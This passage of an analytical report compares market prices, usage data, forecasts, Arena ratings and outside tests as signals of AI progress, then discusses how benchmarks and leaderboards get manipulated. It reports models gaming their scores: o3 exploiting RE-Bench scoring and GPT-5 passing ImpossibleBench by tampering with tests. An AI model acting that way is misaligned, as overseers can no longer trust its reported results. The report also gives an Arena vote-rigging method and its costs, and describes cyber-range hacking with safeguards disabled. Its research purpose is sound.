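The study is reasonable evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but a yield cannot serve as a measure of capability. Faster progress can push yields up or down, depending on how investors expect it to affect growth, inequality and risk. In related work that Andrews and Farboodi cite, Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of models with downloadable weights. The average effect is also far too small to detect after a single release. If yields move by 0.05 points on a typical day, chance alone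 would move them by about 0.4 points over the 60 trading days of the longer window, roughly four times that effect.

The same method showed no lasting response in the S&P 500 index or in the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several leading developers use. This may be consistent with the bond result, because lower yields raise the present value of future profits, which could offset lower growth expectations. But the market most directly exposed to AI gave no clearer signal than government debt.

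### Usage as a market signal

How much customers use a model also indicates what they think of it. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, publishes how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) go to each. Synopticon Research compared companies' shares of these tokens in the eight weeks before a benchmark record and the four weeks after. Anthropic's share rose by 49% on average and OpenAI's by 17%, though OpenAI's median change was a 2% fall. Google's average rise of 4% was not statistically significant.

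These comparisons don't separate the effect of a record from growth that was already under way. The midpoints of the two periods are six weeks apart, so a company whose share grew steadily by 5% a week would show a rise of about 34% even without a new model. That is close to Anthropic's median of 36%.

A model's token share also rises if it writes longer answers or reasons for longer, even if it receives no more requests. Price cuts and free trials also raise it. OpenRouter's data exclude companies that buy directly from the model's developer, so they miss most large business customers. Usage data can show within weeks that developers prefer a new model, which is useful to a customer, but they may prefer it because it is cheaper.

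### Forecasts against outcomes

Forecasters can predict capability directly, and for the past few years most have underestimated it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and for superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved that result in July 2025.

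The institute's later panel, LEAP, has made similar errors. Todd (2026) compared some of the panel's forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI progress than most members, so the first two rows of the table understate the panel's typical error.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
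|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
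| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On both benchmarks, models passed Todd's forecast at least a year early. Todd thinks many forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one because progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether this would last. These errors probably have a common cause, so five misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than five independent ones. If progress slowed, averaging the two trends would make forecasts too high.

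Forecasters made much larger errors about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI produced a solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

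Some forecasts were accurate or too optimistic. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low, at $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

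Crowd forecasts of more distant events have moved a long way. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (If Anyone Builds It) reports that Metaculus users expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022 and in 2033 when asked in 2023. An unbiased forecast should be about as likely to move later as earlier, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that the crowd reacted too little to new information each time.

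But progress sometimes falls short of expectations. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that METR's time horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025. Instead, it was doubling every 135 days, faster than the longer-run rate of every 210 days, but without the large jump those arguments implied.

### Thirteen months to notice, five days to react

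The forecasters who follow AI most closely changed their minds abruptly in November 2026. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had been updating its forecasts every few months. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved only slightly earlier.

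Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given only a 50% chance of it before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

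Their main evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR studied the company for 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, by about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

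METR guessed that AI now caused about 80% of the extra speed. If 80% of the additional 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, the figure Lifland and colleagues used. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

The revision came about 13 months after the acceleration began, but only five days after outsiders could read about it. Almost all of the delay therefore came from limits on access and measurement. Outsiders had little warning from the public record, since the public frontier on Epoch AI's index showed no obvious acceleration.

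*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. A single date can hide wide disagreement. In an earlier round of Sentinel's AI forecasts, its members' individual medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's report, including those of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a risk of AI takeover within a year. These revisions all respond to the same report, so they do not independently confirm it, and many of them will be wrong if METR's estimate is wrong.

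Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are now updating too quickly. METR's measurements of progress in AI research don't show that an automated researcher could soon master fields where data are slow to collect. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments, rather than training, probably explains part of the acceleration.

The first objection seems strong against the forecast about all expert tasks, but it does not refute the forecast about AI research. The second would reduce AI's share of the speed-up but would not remove the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues found that extending the recent rate of progress, with no further help from automation, still gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. But their methods give dates more than a year apart. A version of their full model that matches METR's estimate gives February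 2027, while a projection based on staff's own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

### Could bots update the crowd's forecast?

Human forecasters revise slowly partly because each question takes effort. An AI system could easily reconsider hundreds of questions every hour, which would be useful if its forecasts were good enough. Metaculus tests how well AI systems forecast by running tournaments between bots and professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 tournament, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, which Metaculus judged statistically insignificant. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

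Other comparisons also put the best AI systems about level with human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called the two roughly tied because an AI came third in a recent Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from the institute's own benchmark.

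Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that leading AI systems may largely be copying market prices when they forecast. Forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection matters here because a bot that repeats the price of a contract on Arena's leaderboard adds no information, and a question about unreleased models may have no price to copy.

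Bots could still make crowd forecasts much more current. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) already runs major models on most of the site's open questions, and its fastest tournament repeats every two weeks. If bots had updated the forecast daily, it could have reflected METR's report within hours instead of five days. The 13-month delay before the report would have remained unless the bots had inferred the acceleration from public clues that people missed.

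Their record on such questions will also take longer to establish. The spring tournament used questions that resolved between January and May, so it tested forecasts made at most a few months ahead. A regulator would have to decide whether to rely on a forecast about superhuman AI researchers in 2027 before anyone could score it.

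## Which signal moved first when important models appeared?

No signal moved first every time, for reasons that are fairly easy to trace. Share prices reacted to Claude Mythos Preview 11 days before Anthropic released it beyond a small group. They took a week to react to DeepSeek-R1, even though anyone could download it. When OpenAI released GPT-5, the model immediately ranked first on Arena, while OpenAI's odds in the "best AI model" market fell sharply. GPT-6 Astra had been on Arena for almost three months before a government institute reported that it could break into a hardened computer network.

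Developers rarely publish the date training ended, so the delays here are measured from release and leave out most of the access delay.

### DeepSeek: a week from release to crash

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 26, 2024 | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases its V3 model with a technical report |
| January 3, 2025 | Polymarket's odds on the top model of January 31 have no separate entry for DeepSeek |
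| January 20 | DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model built on V3, with benchmark results |
| January 24 | Arena ranks R1 third overall |
| January 27 | Nvidia's shares fall 17% |
| March 5 | METR publishes its test of R1 |

The first signal came from DeepSeek's own publications. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of chip time for training V3 at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 roughly matched GPT-4o on benchmarks. R1's results were more striking. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek also published the weights, so outsiders could check the benchmark results.

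Prediction markets gave almost no signal about DeepSeek. Mousterou (2025) copied Polymarket's odds on January 3, which were 83% for Gemini, 13% for ChatGPT and 2% for all models not listed separately. The forecasting question *What organization will top the LLM* (2025) quotes Polymarket prices from a week into January that gave Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic a combined 91% chance of leading at the end of 2025. These forecasts were reasonable, since R1 got no higher than third that week and Google did lead at the end of the year. But the important news about DeepSeek was that it had nearly caught up, and a contract that pays only for first place gives traders no reason to consider that.

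Nvidia's shares moved late, and at first in the wrong direction. US markets were closed for a public holiday on January 20, and after the next four days of trading Nvidia was worth more than before R1's release. On Monday, January 27, it lost almost $600 billion in value. R1's scores had not changed over the weekend, and the training cost that alarmed investors had been public for 32 days. But more people were now paying attention, since DeepSeek's app had just reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

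Even the crash is hard to interpret as a measure of capability. Nvidia's share price fell because good models had become cheaper to make and investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. Anyone using the price to gauge AI progress would have mistaken an advance for a setback. The next day, the shares regained more than two-fifths of the loss.

### GPT-5: first on the leaderboard, last in the bet

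| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| About July 10 | METR gets access to GPT-5 |
| Week of August 4 | Polymarket traders see a 75% chance of a release by August 10 |
| August 7 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, METR publishes its report, Arena lists the model on three boards, and OpenAI's odds of having the best model fall from 75% to 14% |
| August 26 | Arena adds GPT-5 to its search board |
| August 31 | Polymarket's contract on the best AI model pays out for Google |

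The first public signal to move was a betting-market price, which concerned only GPT-5's release date. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* attributes the price rise to press leaks and public remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It also mentions speculation that insiders made large purchases from new accounts, but offers no proof.

Betting odds on model quality were badly wrong before GPT-5's launch, then corrected very quickly. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, reports in *GPT-5* that OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% "in the space of an hour". He takes this as a sign of how disappointing the model was. Yet CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting ranked first on Arena in every category.

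Style control explains most of the contradiction. GPT-5 led in Arena's default view, which applies style control, but the contract, as reproduced by Accrue, used scores without it. In a Hacker News discussion of *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5*, one commenter gave the unadjusted scores at launch as 1471 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1462 for GPT-5. That nine-point lead was enough for Google because the contract paid out on any lead.

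Those scores are from launch week and could have shifted by August 31. But Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* shows that Google's side of the contract paid in full. Under the rules, Google must therefore still have been ahead in the unadjusted view, or have tied and won on alphabetical order.

The setting does not explain why traders were so surprised, because the rule had been in the contract all along. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, concludes that traders had expected GPT-5 to lead even with style control off, so the model fell short of expectations on that measure. Some traders may instead or also have misread the board, as the day trader in Raab's story believed. The Brier score for the price of OpenAI's contract improved from 0.56 before the launch to 0.02 an hour later. By September, Polymarket also had a contract with style control on, according to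 Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?*.

The fall in OpenAI's odds carried very little information about capability. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* ranks the model first of the 136 it tracked at the time, three ECI points above the strongest earlier model on the page. Other measures were mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 was level with Claude Opus 4.1 in OpenAI's own tests but four points behind in Epoch AI's (59% to 63%), which used a medium reasoning setting. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* judged it the best model in most respects but not a step change over its competitors. Nvidia's shares, which had lost a sixth of their value over R1, hardly reacted to GPT-5.

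The best forecast in this episode was an extrapolation from past trends. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, had predicted that METR would measure a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from about 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Wildeford therefore saw no reason to expect faster or slower progress than before, while much of the commentary at the time was about failure.

### Claude Mythos: a price before any score

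| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff begin to use an early version widely |
| March 27 | Shares of cybersecurity companies fall after a leak about the model |
| April 7 | Anthropic publishes test results and gives a few partners access |
| April | Mythos Preview becomes the first model to beat the UK AI Security Institute's smaller test network |
| Later in 2026 | The security shares recover |
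| October 26 | Arena's changelog still has no entry for the model |

In this case, the share price was clearly the first public signal because no other was available yet. Arena's users had no access to the model and could not vote on it, independent testers had published nothing, and Anthropic did not release its own scores until 11 days later.

Investors reacted early because somebody leaked the information. Anthropic's staff had already been using the model for 31 days when the leak happened. Without it, the news would presumably have reached the market on April 7 with the official results. Markets can react very quickly to leaked information, but this episode is no evidence that traders can detect an unreleased model without a leak.

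Whether the shares moved "wrongly" depends on which fear is being judged. The fear that a new model was unusually good at hacking was borne out within weeks, when Mythos Preview got through a simulated network that no earlier model had got through. The network was small and weakly defended, but the test measured hacking ability directly. The fear that security companies would earn less looks weaker, since their shares recovered. A model that finds and exploits software flaws can hurt these companies by doing their work more cheaply, or help them by frightening their customers into spending more. Restricting the release to defensive work may have made the benefit to these companies look more likely. Other news also moved the shares over those months, so the recovery can't be attributed to any one cause.

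A regulator could reasonably have telephoned Anthropic because of the fall on March 27. But a regulator who used the price as a running measure of danger would have taken the recovery as a sign that the danger had passed, although the recovery certainly did not mean that the capability had gone away.

The newest Claude model on Arena that month was Opus 4.7, which Arena added to its text board on April 17. However, a developer can apparently let Arena's users judge a model that it does not offer to everyone. Gemini 4 Argon appeared on three boards on September 30, the same month Google limited public access to it.

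### GPT-6 Astra: 87 days from leaderboard to cyber test

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| September 5 | Arena lists GPT-6 Astra on its web development board |
| September 8 | Agent board |
| September 11 | Text board |
| September 13 | Vision and document boards |
| September 30 | Polymarket's monthly contract on the best AI model pays out for Anthropic |
| October 13 | Arena's search board |
| October 23 | Epoch AI has Astra tied for first place on the ECI |
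| December 1 | The UK AI Security Institute reports that Astra can compromise its hardest test network |

General ratings came first in this episode and gave little hint of what followed. Astra only tied for first place on the ECI, and it did not lead Arena's text board when either the September or the October contract settled. A reader of those signals in late October would have concluded that OpenAI's model was about as good as its rivals' best.

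The institute's report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), describes how both models compromised the range without help in every run they completed. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or models practise attacks, and this one had no deliberately planted way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Arena had added Sol and Astra to its text board only six weeks apart.

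The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The result shows what Astra can do without safeguards, but not that an ordinary customer could do the same. It is a good reason to care whether the safeguards hold and whether anyone could steal the weights.

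The institute was probably not the first to know. It thinks the result supports OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest risk level. OpenAI's perfect score on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench was an early sign, but it did not show whether Astra would fail on a harder network or get through it easily.

### The delays compared

The table shows days from each model's release, with negative numbers for earlier events. Day zero is the restricted release for Mythos Preview and the first Arena listing for GPT-6 Astra, so the other delays for GPT-6 Astra may be slightly too short.

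| Signal | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large move in a market price | 7 (Nvidia) | 0 (OpenAI's odds) | −11 (security shares) | – |
| Developer's own test results | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or earlier |
| Text Arena rating | 4 | 0 | None by day 202 | 6 |
| Outside test of risky abilities | 44 (METR) | 0 (METR) | 23 or less (UK institute) | 87 (UK institute) |

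Developers' own results were the most consistent of these signals, appearing at release in all four episodes because developers always have access to their own models. But developers also choose which tests to run, which settings to use, and what to leave out. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's announcements for GPT-5 gave no comparisons with other companies' models.

Traders can move a market price without access to the model or arena votes, as soon as they hear something they think will affect a payout. This is why the price could move before Mythos Preview was available, and why it could also fail to reflect a public technical report for a month. The delay is irregular because it depends on leaks and traders' attention.

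An Arena rating requires public or semi-public access to a model, followed by votes. Voting on GPT-5 had evidently begun before its release. R1's rating depended on votes cast after release, but the delay was short, at four days.

The timing of results varied most for tests of dangerous abilities, from the day of release to almost three months later, and much of that variation comes from when the testers could start. METR spent broadly similar amounts of time on GPT-5 and R1, but it could begin testing GPT-5 before the launch. The UK institute's report supports this explanation. It also covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, so the result for the newer model arrived within 30 days of release. Running the attack evidently causes little of the delay, and it is inexpensive, with a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. More of the wait probably comes from building a realistic network,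 getting a version of the model without safeguards and checking the results, though the institute may also have held back the first result to publish the two together.

### Why general ratings missed the hacking

An overall rating hides a large change that affects only a small share of votes. Suppose 1% of the votes on a model come from requests about network security, and a new version raises its win rate on those requests from 50% to 90% while staying at 50% on everything else. Its overall win rate rises only to 50.4%, which is worth less than three points on Arena's scale. Distinguishing even this large an improvement at hacking from chance would take roughly 100,000 votes for each version.

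Even that 1% would overstate what voters see. People rarely ask a chatbot to take over a company's network, and when they do, the safeguards are supposed to block the request. Someone who gets good advice about a suspicious email learns nothing about whether the model could have carried out the attack.

Voters may also be unable to judge. Wildeford compares them to people who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one.

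The other part of the explanation is that a long attack can go from impossible to routine suddenly. If an attack has 30 steps and all of them have to work, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 74% of the time. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of only nine points, even though the model could now usually complete the attack. In a real attack, a model can notice a failure and try another route, but the same pattern would help to explain how one model could never finish the institute's network and the next could finish it in every completed run.

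On October 8, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions with AI agents to measure problems such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. The index is more relevant to safety than votes between two answers, but it measures how models behave in ordinary work. A model that behaves well there may still be able to break into a network when someone asks it to with the safeguards off, and only a test of that ability would reveal it.

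### How little four episodes can prove

These episodes are all famous, two of them because share prices fell, so this selection makes markets look more responsive than they are. Arena added 13 models to its text board in September 2026 alone, and GPT-6 Astra is the only one included here. A fair count would also include launches that markets did not react to.

The sample is also very small. Only three episodes include a large price move, and in one of them the price clearly moved before Arena's text rating. If those three were a random sample, the 95% interval for how often prices lead would be about 1% to 91%. Even if prices had led in four cases out of four, the interval would extend down to 40%. If prices led in half of 40 launches, it would be 34% to 66%, which is still wide but would exclude very low and very high rates.

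The order can depend on how large a price change counts as a move. Nvidia fell about 3% on Friday, January 24, the day Arena ranked R1, and 17% the following Monday. With a 2% threshold, the share price and the rating moved on the same day, but with a 10% threshold, the share price moved three days after the rating. A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the data can get either result.

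A systematic comparison would therefore have to set its rules in advance. It could reasonably include every model that set a new high on the ECI, with a separate list for models that set a record in a particular field such as cybersecurity. For each model, researchers would need the times of the first leak, outside access, rating and independent test, along with minute-by-minute market prices. They would also need to count false alarms. If security shares fall sharply on ten days a year and a new model causes only one of those falls, a sharp fall is a poor warning even if it comes early.

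Epoch AI publishes some of the data such a study would need, in a table of models' release dates, type of access and ECI scores. However, scores are missing where they would be most useful. The table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, dated May 8, 2026, with no score. The existing scores are also imprecise enough to matter. GPT-5.4 mini has an interval from 145.8 to 155.0, and at the frontier's recent pace nine points is almost eight months of progress, much longer than most of the delays the study would try to measure.

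Arena's records need cleaning too. On October 12, Arena changed how it counts failed commands on its agent board, which shifted many models' scores even though the models themselves hadn't changed. In a dataset that logged every score change, these shifts would look like new information about the models.

The date that matters most to a regulator, when the capability first existed, is also the hardest to get. Anthropic disclosed when its staff began using Mythos Preview, which shows that 31 days passed without a public signal before the leak. The equivalent period is unknown for the other three models, and it could easily be longer than any delay in the table.

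## Which of these signals can be manipulated, and at what cost?

Most ways of distorting these signals cost little, and several break no rules. A developer can choose which version of a model to submit and which results to publish. Voters can favour a model they recognise, and a trader with a few thousand dollars can move the price in a thinly traded market. Documented cases include selective submission by developers and alleged trading on secret information, but the evidence on organised vote rigging comes from simulations.

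### Training to the test

The most direct way to cheat on a benchmark is to train a model on the test questions and answers. Only a developer can do this, and it costs almost nothing because a few hundred questions add very little to the training data. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites work by Suri and colleagues, who manipulated benchmark leaderboards by submitting models trained on the test sets.

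Contamination also happens by accident, since developers collect training data from the same websites that test makers use. When OpenAI's engineers audited SWE-bench Verified, every frontier model they tried could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. This shows that the models had been trained on the material, but not how much that raised their scores.

Testing models on new problems similar to those in an existing test gives a better idea of the effect. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new grade-school arithmetic problems to match an old benchmark, GSM8K. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models showed little difference.

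Training on questions that resemble the test can raise scores far more, and it isn't clearly cheating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a small model on data in which 0%, 30% and 70% of the examples came from Arena contests. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts on which an AI judges the answers. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. Their scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data brought no general improvement.

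LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the result proves nothing about Arena ratings because ArenaHard involves no human votes. That is fair, but the result is still good evidence about benchmarks, because a modest amount of training more than doubled one score while leaving another roughly unchanged.

Test makers can guard against manipulation by keeping questions private or replacing them regularly, as LiveBench does, but this makes scores harder to compare over time.

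### Choosing what to report, and models that cheat

A developer can also mislead people with results that are individually correct. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The team had used different models for different benchmarks, so a customer may not have been able to get all the advertised scores from any one model.

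Small scoring decisions also affect results. Llama 4's scores on Artificial Analysis, an independent testing site, rose after the site began accepting answers such as "The best answer is A" on multiple-choice questions, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Such differences can arise without anyone cheating. An outside tester who runs every model under the same published rules removes most of the freedom to choose favorable scoring, though the rules may still suit some models better than others.

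Sometimes the model inflates its own score. Coding benchmarks usually check a program by running tests, so an agent can pass by tampering with the tests or finding the expected answer. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on a larger set of software tasks. In one run, o3 found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already computed.

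*ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 paper by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, isolates this behaviour by changing the tests to contradict the instructions, so a model that passes must have ignored the instructions or exploited the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of tasks adapted from SWE-bench. Testers can count such runs as failures, but they first have to read the records or build a reliable detector, which takes time.

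### The best of ten identical models

A developer can gain points on Arena without improving its model. It enters several versions under code names, sees their ratings in private and releases the one that scored highest.

Singh and colleagues documented how widely developers used this option. They combined public records with data that the AI company Cohere had received as a participant. The combined data covered about two million contests and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. In contests they scraped between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's vision board. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

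Testing many versions inflates the best score because every rating is partly luck. If *n* versions are equally strong, the highest rating will on average be too high by

expected excess = standard error × *e*ₙ,

where *e*ₙ is the average highest value among *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. With ten versions, *e*ₙ is 1.54. A standard error of 10 points, which is roughly what 1,200 votes give, therefore makes the winner look about 15 points too strong.

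| Versions tested | *e*ₙ | Excess with 1,200 votes each (points) | Excess with 3,000 votes each (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 14 |

LMArena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the table's 14. Singh and colleagues reported much larger effects from a simulation, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of ratings arbitrarily. By the formula above, the first figure requires a standard deviation of 65 points among the versions' ratings, and the second requires 27. Luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points even with only 1,000 votes, so both figures depend on users really preferring some versions to others.

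Copies or versions of the same model can receive different arena scores. Cohere entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap is unremarkable, as LMArena pointed out. Cohere also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it is probably not all luck.

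More votes remove only the part of the gain that came from luck. If luck in its first 1,200 votes raised a version's rating by 15 points, the excess falls to about 8 points after 1,200 new votes and to 1.5 after 10,800. A version that users prefer keeps its lead. LMArena considers this good because it helps developers find their best models. But it's a problem for anyone using the rating to track capability, because a developer can search for the most likeable style and rise in the ranking with a model that has no new capabilities.

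The search costs developers little because they pay to run their models, but Arena's users judge the outputs for free. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside about 400 public ones.

### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives a developer more of the prompts that Arena's users write. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three. A developer that serves its model through its own API sees every prompt the model receives, but a developer whose model runs on another company's service could request only 20% of the data.

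These prompts are useful in training because some of them recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues also found that models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with 3.3% for models from Reka, a smaller company.

LMArena objected to a claim that open models received only 8.8% of Arena's data, and put their share at 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only downloadable weights, or 38.6% together. The two totals are close, so most of the dispute is about which models count as open. On either count, the data is concentrated among a few large developers, although LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

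### Llama 4 on the board

Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest known case of a developer tuning a model for Arena. When Meta launched the model on April 5, 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the model entered the public leaderboard in second place, after the 27 private tests.

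The downloadable version was different. Three days after the launch, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the listed model to optimise for human preference, as Willison recorded. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests. In these, The Decoder found that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

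*Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the standard version came 32nd when LMArena added it. In Cohere's experiment, 38 points covered ten places, so a fall of thirty places would be worth over 100 points if models were spaced similarly near the top. By the table's estimate, luck in choosing among 27 equally good versions would add at most 20 points. Most of the difference must therefore have come from tuning. This means voters did prefer the experimental version, but its rating was for a product Meta had not released.

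### What Arena has changed

Arena's April 2026 policy requires a developer that lists a model shortly before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The policy addresses the problem with Llama 4, where the version listed on Arena was not the one released to the public.

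Arena has done less about private testing. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every private result permanently and to limit how many versions each developer could test at once, for example to three. Developers may still test several versions, subject to Arena's capacity, and need not reveal the ones they drop. Arena has, however, changed how it labels scores. In May 2025, LMArena began marking a score as "provisional" if more than ten models had been tested privately in parallel, and the label stayed until 2,000 new votes came in. The current "preliminary" label applies after any anonymous test, but the policy no longer sets a number of votes for removing it.

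A label warns readers but doesn't correct the score. Arena could completely remove the part of the score due to luck by discarding all votes cast before the release. If a new model collects about 1,500 votes a day, as estimated earlier, this would delay its first rating by less than a day, which seems worth it.

Arena also agreed to publish a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that Arena had almost stopped showing to users, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. In one of their simulations, retiring a single model while users' requests were changing reordered the remaining models. Arena's decisions about which models to retire can therefore affect the ranking even if nobody cheats.

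### Buying votes

An outsider who wants to promote a model has to recognise it while its name is hidden. Asking "Which model are you?" often works, but Arena discards votes from conversations that reveal a name. A better method is to send the same prompt to many models in advance and train a simple program to recognise each one's habitual wording.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), whose authors worked with Arena's developers, tested whether a program could tell which of 22 models had written an answer. The program used only counts of the words in each answer, and with well-chosen prompts it recognised most target models more than 95% of the time. The title of another paper, *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, suggests that image generators can also be identified from their output.

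The researchers then simulated an attacker using 1.7 million real votes. Moving a Gemini model from second place to first took 696 votes. The attacker had to start about 45,000 conversations to get them, because the target appeared in only a small share. The paper estimates the cost as

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the recognition program.

Without defences, the first two terms are close to zero and the whole attack costs about $440. If Arena required a new prompt for every action, each action would cost about $2.20, and 45,000 actions would cost $99,000.

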